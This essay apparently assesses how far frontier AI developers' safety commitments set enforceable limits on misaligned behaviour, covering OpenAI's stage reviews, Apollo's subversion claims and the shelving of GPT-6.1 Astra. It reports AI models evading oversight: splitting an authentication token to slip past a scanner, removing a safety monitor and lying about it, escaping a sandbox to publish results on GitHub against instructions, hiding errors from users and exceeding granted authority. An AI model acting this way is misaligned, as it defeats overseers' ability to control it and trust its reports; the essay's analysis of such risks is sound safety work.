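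OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a requirement where the company had previously described only a proposal. OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside customers can use it. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

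This is a sensible arrangement, and the closest any of the five companies has come to passing the test. It names the steps and implies that a model that fails a review goes no further. But "stronger" only compares the requirement with OpenAI's earlier practice and doesn't set a level. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations but doesn't have to. The requirement also appears in a blog post rather than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and it could make the requirement much firmer by adding it there with a limit attached.

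OpenAI has set numerical standards for how quickly it responds to misbehaviour, but it has published no comparable limit on how often its models may misbehave. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

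### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made the clearest promise of a safety case. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, requires one before the external launch of any model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. For levels concerning machine-learning research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use. The requirement still depends on what a model can do, and for most of the listed risks the safety case addresses whether safeguards would stop people from misusing the model. The misalignment provisions also depend on ability, specifically whether a model can reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. Google DeepMind has therefore promised to make a safety case before certain deployments, but has not set limits on model behaviour. The company reportedly revised the framework in April 2026 and may have changed these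 provisions.

Meta's framework, as it stood in December 2025, covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it contains no promise about misaligned behaviour. Meta does allow tests for such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in May 2026 Apollo examined Meta's Muse Spark model for sabotage, covert actions, attempts to subvert oversight and evaluation awareness, among other things. Meta clearly thinks these things matter, but it remains free to release the model whatever the tests find.

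xAI did set a number. Its 2025 framework made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. On paper this comes close to passing the test, because it has a measured behaviour, a limit and a step. But a model could lie in 49% of the benchmark's cases and still qualify, and a benchmark score is weak evidence about how an agent acts during long tasks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to deployment decisions. xAI may have tightened or dropped the limit since, and its example shows that a numerical promise can be easy to check and still assure almost nothing.

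| Company | What it promises | When it applies | Standard of proof | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports that include misaligned behaviour | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | Verbal ratings; no limit on behaviour | Company officers; outside review mandatory only in some cases | Officers decide |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for dangerous abilities; research on scheming | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safety Advisory Group advises | No deployment without sufficient safeguards |
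| OpenAI, 2026 guidelines and stage reviews | Safety cases for training; "stronger evidence" of alignment | Before or during reinforcement learning; before each new stage of use | No published limit on behaviour | Three senior leaders with vetoes over training; the advisory group "may" review | Veto or pause; model does not advance |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Safety case once a model reaches a relevant capability level | Before external launch and some large internal uses | Risk reduced to an acceptable level | Company governance bodies | No launch without an adequate case |
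| Meta (as of December 2025) | Nothing on misaligned behaviour | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | None stated |
| xAI (2025 version) | Dishonesty below a set rate | Before deployment | Below one in two on one benchmark | xAI | Not acceptable for deployment, but no clear procedure |

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI gives a better idea of what a demonstration would involve. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. As thezvi quotes them, the claims are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods.

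To support the claim about training, Apollo would have to show that training did not reward subversion. It will have records of what models did in training, including the rewards they received and, where available, their reasoning. It could compare attempts at the same task to see whether those in which the model hid a mistake scored higher than honest ones. It can also question checkpoints from different points in training. If concealment received higher rewards on some group of tasks and became more common afterwards, the claim would fail for that training run.

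According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user. This is a reason to suspect that training rewarded concealment, but it is not proof, since the behaviour could have another cause. Apollo could find out by checking whether attempts that contained such instructions received higher rewards than those that did not.

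One case of subversion that Apollo Research can reproduce is enough to disprove the claim about tests, whereas supporting it takes many realistic attempts and some evidence that the model did not recognise them as tests. Apollo has already assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. This finding is weaker than the claim requires, because a model can be no worse than those models and still occasionally subvert its developers.

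The result will also depend on what counts as subversion. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope and used fake identities to deceive simulated software developers. Those developers were not OpenAI's, so a narrow definition would exclude the deception. Apollo needs to settle the definition before it sees the results, or the results could influence its choice.

The claim about internal use concerns the past, so a single confirmed attempt would refute it. OpenAI's own accounts make the claim hard to defend in general. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the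 scanner never processed the whole token. The model told the user what it was doing, so OpenAI could argue that the action was not covert. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and then lied about it. OpenAI could not defend that incident in the same way, and if it happened during ordinary internal use, the claim is false for Astra as worded.

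The claim might still hold for the models and months Apollo examines. To support it, Apollo would need complete logs and a measurement of how often its search misses misconduct. If the search caught only half of the cases Apollo had planted, for example, finding no real misconduct would be weak evidence that none occurred.

Reviewers cannot tell from the logs whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, because that depends on what would happen if a model tried it. Apollo could prompt or train a copy of a model to pursue a hidden goal and measure how often OpenAI's monitors catch it. It could also test whether the model can carry out a complicated deception without writing down its plan. If the model can, the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable fails. Researchers currently rely heavily on models writing down their plans. In its work on scheming, OpenAI warned that the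 field was "unprepared" for models that know they are being tested and whose reasoning nobody can read.

The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on this one. If a model can plan without leaving a readable trace, a clean test or log may mean only that nobody noticed the planning. The long-running model's reasoning was fully visible, which is mildly encouraging. But this shows only that one model did not hide its reasoning on one occasion, when it may have had no reason to.

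Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, OpenAI would not yet have passed the test for a commitment, because none of the claims contains a rate and OpenAI has apparently not said what it would do if Apollo rejected one. OpenAI could fix the second problem without changing Apollo's work by announcing beforehand that, if Apollo rejected a claim, it would not use the model internally until it had corrected the fault.

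### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Thezvi relays that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It was also worse at staying within its authority: it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

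OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from its training pause that month. It told the Journal that Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. OpenAI kept most of the underlying work, since it hoped to train further models from the same base.

No published commitment clearly required this. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deceiving users, and OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published at about the same time, cover training but not release. In the interviews that thezvi quotes, neither Jain nor Sam Altman cited a clause. Altman said the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users.

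OpenAI's November post provides some evidence for the other view. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because the model needed "more time to meet our safety standards". This suggests that OpenAI had a standard and the model missed it. The Preparedness Framework could also support this view. If OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, as it had rated GPT-6 Astra, the framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk. It is harder to argue that safeguards do this when a powerful hacking model ignores the limits of its task. But this argument is a reconstruction, and OpenAI has apparently not explained the decision in these terms.

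The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI used its discretion, guided by internal standards that outsiders cannot read. It probably made the right decision, despite some disadvantage to itself. But it could equally have released the model with a warning, and no outsider could have shown that it had broken a promise.

Jain's explanation was that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which also suggests that the internal standard may be relative to the previous model. But GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets too in the UK institute's simulations. If a new model only has to be no worse than the last one, the last one's faults become acceptable. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, and readers could apply it to GPT-6.2 Astra and every later model.

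### Whether training should wait for the evidence

Developers have a serious argument against fixed limits: nobody yet knows how to write good ones. OpenAI's experience with its long-running internal model supports this argument. The company's existing tests missed the model's new kinds of failure, which employees discovered during limited, monitored use. OpenAI then withdrew access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

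This model would have passed a strict limit based on the old tests. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers must combine testing with monitored use and the ability to withdraw a model. It also wants others to help define the standard. In September it argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

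Critics accept that the science is weak but draw the opposite conclusion. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI treats reinforcement learning as something that must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He argued that training should be allowed only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if such a guarantee is hard to give, that is the laboratory's problem. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a similar rule. Thezvi is more moderate and would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

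OpenAI's example also supports the critics' case. In one evaluation, the long-running model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same contest had already seen the method and used it. No one was hurt, and the method was useful. But if a developer relies on use to reveal failures, some will reach outsiders before it can react.

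Heelan's guarantee is too much to ask, since no finite number of tests can rule out every failure. But weak science does not excuse developers from setting some limit on how often their models misbehave. A developer cannot show that its model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, but about 300 realistic trials without misbehaviour can support a limit of 1%. It could publish that limit now, say what it will do if the model fails to meet it, and lower the limit as its methods improve. If someone later discovers a new kind of failure, the developer can add a test for it.

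Waiting for evidence is also more practical than developers sometimes suggest, because OpenAI has done it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The September pause lasted 11 days, IT之家 reports. In both cases OpenAI waited for weeks, not years. But it did not say publicly beforehand how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resumed because the model had met a standard or because the company had waited as long as it was willing to.

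On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On OpenAI's main dataset, The Vanguard USA reports, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

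On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Perplexity measures ability, not whether a model behaves well, so it could at most determine when the evidence is due. It is also an imperfect trigger, because a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without any change in its perplexity, and because outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal's behavioural requirements are still mostly unspecified. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, but he did not say how reliable it would have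 to be.

InfoCom reports that the proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind their rivals. That is a good reason to want everyone to sign, but OpenAI can publish the monitoring standard its own next model must meet without anyone else's agreement.
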